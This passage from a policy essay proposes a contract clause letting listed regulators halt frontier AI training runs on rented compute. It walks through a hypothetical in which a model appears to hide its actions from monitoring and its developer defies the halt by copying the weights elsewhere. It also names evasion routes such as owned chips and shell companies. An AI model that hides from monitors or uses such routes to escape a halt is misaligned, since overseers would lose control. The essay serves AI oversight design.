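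The waiver also has a precedent in banking. Under the FSB's standard, the law should protect a failing bank's directors from lawsuits for complying with the authority's decisions. But legislatures may dislike broad waivers. SB 1047, for example, would have voided contract terms that shifted liability for breaking its rules. A halt clause should therefore excuse only obedience to the order and leave a provider liable for carelessly deleting the weights.

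Enforcement is the weakest part of the draft, which would protect a provider that wants to obey a halt order much better than it would compel one that doesn't. If a customer sues its provider for stopping the machines, the provider can rely on the customer's waiver, and an English judge only has to apply the contract. If the provider ignores the order, the foreign authority has to ask the judge to make it comply. The judge may well refuse on the ground that a foreign government is trying to enforce its own public law through a contract. A private trustee could hold the right to sue instead, as one did for PrivatBank's noteholders, but a judge might decide that the trustee is really acting for the foreign government and refuse that claim too.

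### A Friday evening in three countries

Wray is an invented AI developer in country A. It rents 20,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each from Brant, a compute provider in country B, so it pays $50,000 an hour. The chips are in country C, in a building owned by a local company, Skell. English law governs the contracts. Wray's contract with Brant, like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, lets the provider suspend service in response to a government order only if the order legally binds the provider.

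At 6 p.m. on Friday, A's AI regulator orders Wray to stop a training run because the unfinished model appears to be hiding its actions from Wray's monitoring. The regulator sends the order to Brant at the same time. Wray thinks the order is based on a false alarm and continues the run.

| Time | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Brant's night staff forward the order to a lawyer | Brant's night staff check the signature and call the regulator |
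| 6.20 p.m. | Wray starts copying the weights to another provider | Brant and Skell cut the cluster's outside links |
| 7 p.m. | Wray has finished copying, and the run continues | Brant has saved the run's progress and stopped it, and Skell confirms that the machines are idle |
| Saturday morning | The lawyer advises that A's order does not bind Brant and that obeying it could mean paying damages | Brant reports to the regulator and sends Wray the reasons for the order |
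| Sunday, 6 p.m. | A has asked B and C for help, but neither has a procedure for this | Wray has asked the regulator to reconsider |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | The run continues while officials in B look for a legal power to stop it | The halt ends unless A has renewed it |

Without the clause, the halt fails because Brant follows its lawyer's sensible advice. The clause makes the halt work, and A pays Brant $3.6 million for the 72 hours, which is cheap for an emergency. A could recover the money from Wray if a court found that Wray had unlawfully defied the order.

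The network links must be cut first. If the model has a trillion weights stored in two bytes each, Wray can send a 2-terabyte copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. If Wray had started at 6 p.m., it would have copied three-quarters of the model by the time Brant cut the links. The regulator should therefore contact the provider before the developer. Large developers will resist this, since some, like Meta, have negotiated a right to be warned first.

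The halt also stops only this run. If Wray already had a copy of the weights with a provider outside the scheme, it could resume there if it could find enough chips. Splitting the work into pieces too small for the clause to cover would be difficult. Heim and colleagues reason that each new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest runs, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it, and few providers have the capacity. But Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given capability requires. The authorities would therefore have to keep revising the threshold.

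### If B's government refuses

B's government may object because Brant is about to lose its largest customer, or because companies in B depend on Wray. If the government merely disapproves, Brant can still stop the machines, because carrying out a contract does not normally require a government's permission. But if B forbids Brant to comply, as a blocking statute would, Brant has to obey B.

The flow-down term gives A another way to carry out the halt. Skell has made the same promise in its contract with Brant, so A can send the order directly to Skell, which controls the building and its connections. B would then have to persuade C to intervene or find a way to pressure Skell. If C also objected, the clause would fail and A would have to return to diplomacy.

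The draft gives B and C no formal say for the first 72 hours, when speed matters most. After that, either can end the halt by objecting to a renewal. Some of A's justified halts would end early as a result. But few governments would let their companies sign a clause allowing a foreign regulator to keep machines idle for months. B and C will also have had time to read A's reasons by Monday evening.

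As under Britain's Banking Act, host governments might be allowed to object only on stated grounds, such as harm to essential services or unequal treatment of their own companies. If a host government did not decide, the halt would continue.

### If the developer owns its chips

Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so they have no compute contract to which the clause could be added. Google, for example, builds data centres for its own AI products. This hardly matters if the data centre is in A, because A's officials can enforce the order themselves. But if Wray owned a data centre in C, A would need help from C's government or from another company that the data centre depended on.

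There may be such a company. Mayer Brown notes that an AI business may own or lease its chips but keep them in a co-location centre, where another company provides the space. That company could accept the clause. If Wray also owned the building, it would still buy electricity. But a power cut is a crude way to stop a computer system, and an electricity supplier has little reason to agree to one.

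A developer could also set up a separate company to own the chips and rent them from it. The two would then have a compute contract, but neither would want to carry out the halt. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties of a compute provider to companies that use their own machines, and would add outside scrutiny where provider and developer have close ties, because both gain from false reports. Both measures have to come from legislation, since a promise between two parts of the same group gives little assurance.

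Al Ramiah and colleagues would build the controls into the chips. Their "Compute Pause Button" includes limits on how much computation a chip can perform, licences for using it, and a worldwide register of who has which chips. In one version Perez describes, a chip stops unless its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its authorisation. An owner in C could not defeat a halt just by ignoring it, because the chips would stop when their authorisation lapsed.

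This would solve the problem of owned chips better than any contract, but Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the hardware is not ready. It would also give whoever renewed the authorisations a permanent power over data centres around the world. A government nervous about a 72-hour clause would surely be more nervous about this power.

### If the order is mistaken or abusive

Suppose A's regulator misread a log and the model was not hiding anything. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The government then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for a decision. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no time limit on the halt.

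The draft clause would require A to renew the order on Monday evening, with fresh reasons, whether or not it had answered Wray. If A renewed once for seven days and then admitted its mistake, Wray would have lost ten days and A would owe Brant $12 million in fees. A court could easily calculate the fees, but the harm to Wray's competitive position would be much harder to measure, so governments would probably insist on a cap.

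An abusive order is a bigger problem. If A's government wants to punish Wray for supporting the opposition, it can still give plausible written safety reasons. Wray's right to challenge the order in A's courts is worth little if those courts are not independent. The conditions for joining the schedule should therefore include independent courts, a published law that limits halt orders to serious dangers, and a written waiver of the government's immunity from compensation claims. Without a waiver, immunity can block such claims, as it did when Credit Suisse's bondholders sued Switzerland in New York.

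Companies could remove an authority from the schedule if its country stopped meeting the conditions, much as the 2014 ISDA protocol let signatories opt out after some changes to a resolution regime. Removal would protect future customers but not Wray. Wray's quickest protection would be an objection from B or C after 72 hours, which is another reason to give host governments a say.

### Who could make the clause universal

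Bank regulators got clients to sign stay clauses by forbidding banks to trade with those who refused. No regulator has the same control over compute providers, but governments control several things that providers want.

**Chip export licences.** The United States could license exports of AI chips only to buyers that include the clause in their large contracts. Chavez reports that the United States has already promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as the country keeps to agreed security terms. Mayer Brown also warns that companies may need American authorisation before transferring access to computing power abroad, which would give officials another opportunity to ask for the clause.

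Heim and colleagues discuss a broader version, in which only countries that adopt an oversight scheme can buy the most advanced chips. They warn that it could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners keep their lead. A licence condition also doesn't affect chips that buyers already have, although these matter less as newer ones replace them.

**Public procurement.** Governments could refuse to buy cloud services from providers that reject the clause, and could also offer something in return for accepting it. The American AI Exports Program gives diplomatic and financial support to exports of American AI, and Chavez suggests using its deals to limit Washington's power to cut off foreign customers. The same contracts could include a halt clause. The buyer would accept emergency halts by listed authorities, and the United States would promise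 notice and reasons before other cut-offs. That would be fairer than a bare demand, but it would cover only the programme's providers and customers.

**Frontier AI laws.** SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run its models, but the fine for a first violation would have been only $50,000 at most. The U.S. House bill allows fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order, but it does not cover companies that only rent out chips. A law with the coverage of SB 1047 and the penalties of the House bill would give domestic providers a strong reason to cooperate. It could also require them to include the clause in their contracts with foreign subcontractors.

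Such laws would probably be most effective if the main providers' home countries passed them together. The ISDA protocol for the American rules needed more than 33,000 parties. A halt protocol might need only a few dozen, because few companies can supply enough computing power for frontier training. But a developer that rents chips worth billions of dollars can bargain much harder than a pension fund with one swap.

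Chip licences would help with providers in other countries. But if Washington used them alone, foreign governments would suspect that the schedule in effect listed only the United States. The United States would have to accept some foreign authorities' orders against machines run by American companies. Congress may find this the hardest condition to agree to.

### Objections

The clause would help other governments more than the United States. Washington can already stop an American provider, because its orders override the contract, but a British or French authority has no comparable power over American companies' machines outside its own territory. European governments fear an American kill switch over their systems and may see the clause as another. That objection is partly right, because the United States could avoid the clause's time limits and compensation by issuing orders under its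 existing laws instead. Chavez therefore argues that limits on the American powers should eventually be in legislation.

Another objection is that the obstacle to a halt is often technical. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm from a public database and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Among incidents where a stop was possible in principle, those involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system, not the legal authority to use it. An agent may depend on a model in one place, a program on another company's server and tools run by several others. Stopping one of these leaves the rest running, and no halt can recall an email or a payment the agent has already sent.

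That is a good reason not to expect the clause to control agents already running in many systems. It is less of a problem for training runs on rented clusters, where the provider can cut off the account. The clause should still require regular drills, since staff who have never carried out a halt may not manage one within an hour.

A compute provider would want legal protection before acting against one of its largest customers at a foreign government's request. In a real emergency, providers might cooperate without any clause, as antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers did to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. A participant Perez quotes recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". But those companies were fighting a worm that none of their customers wanted.

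Developers may also move to providers that don't use the clause. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country can push the riskiest projects to places with less oversight. The chip shortage limits such moves for now, but Mayer Brown expects it to ease as providers expand. Governments would therefore find it easier to introduce the clause while chips are still scarce.
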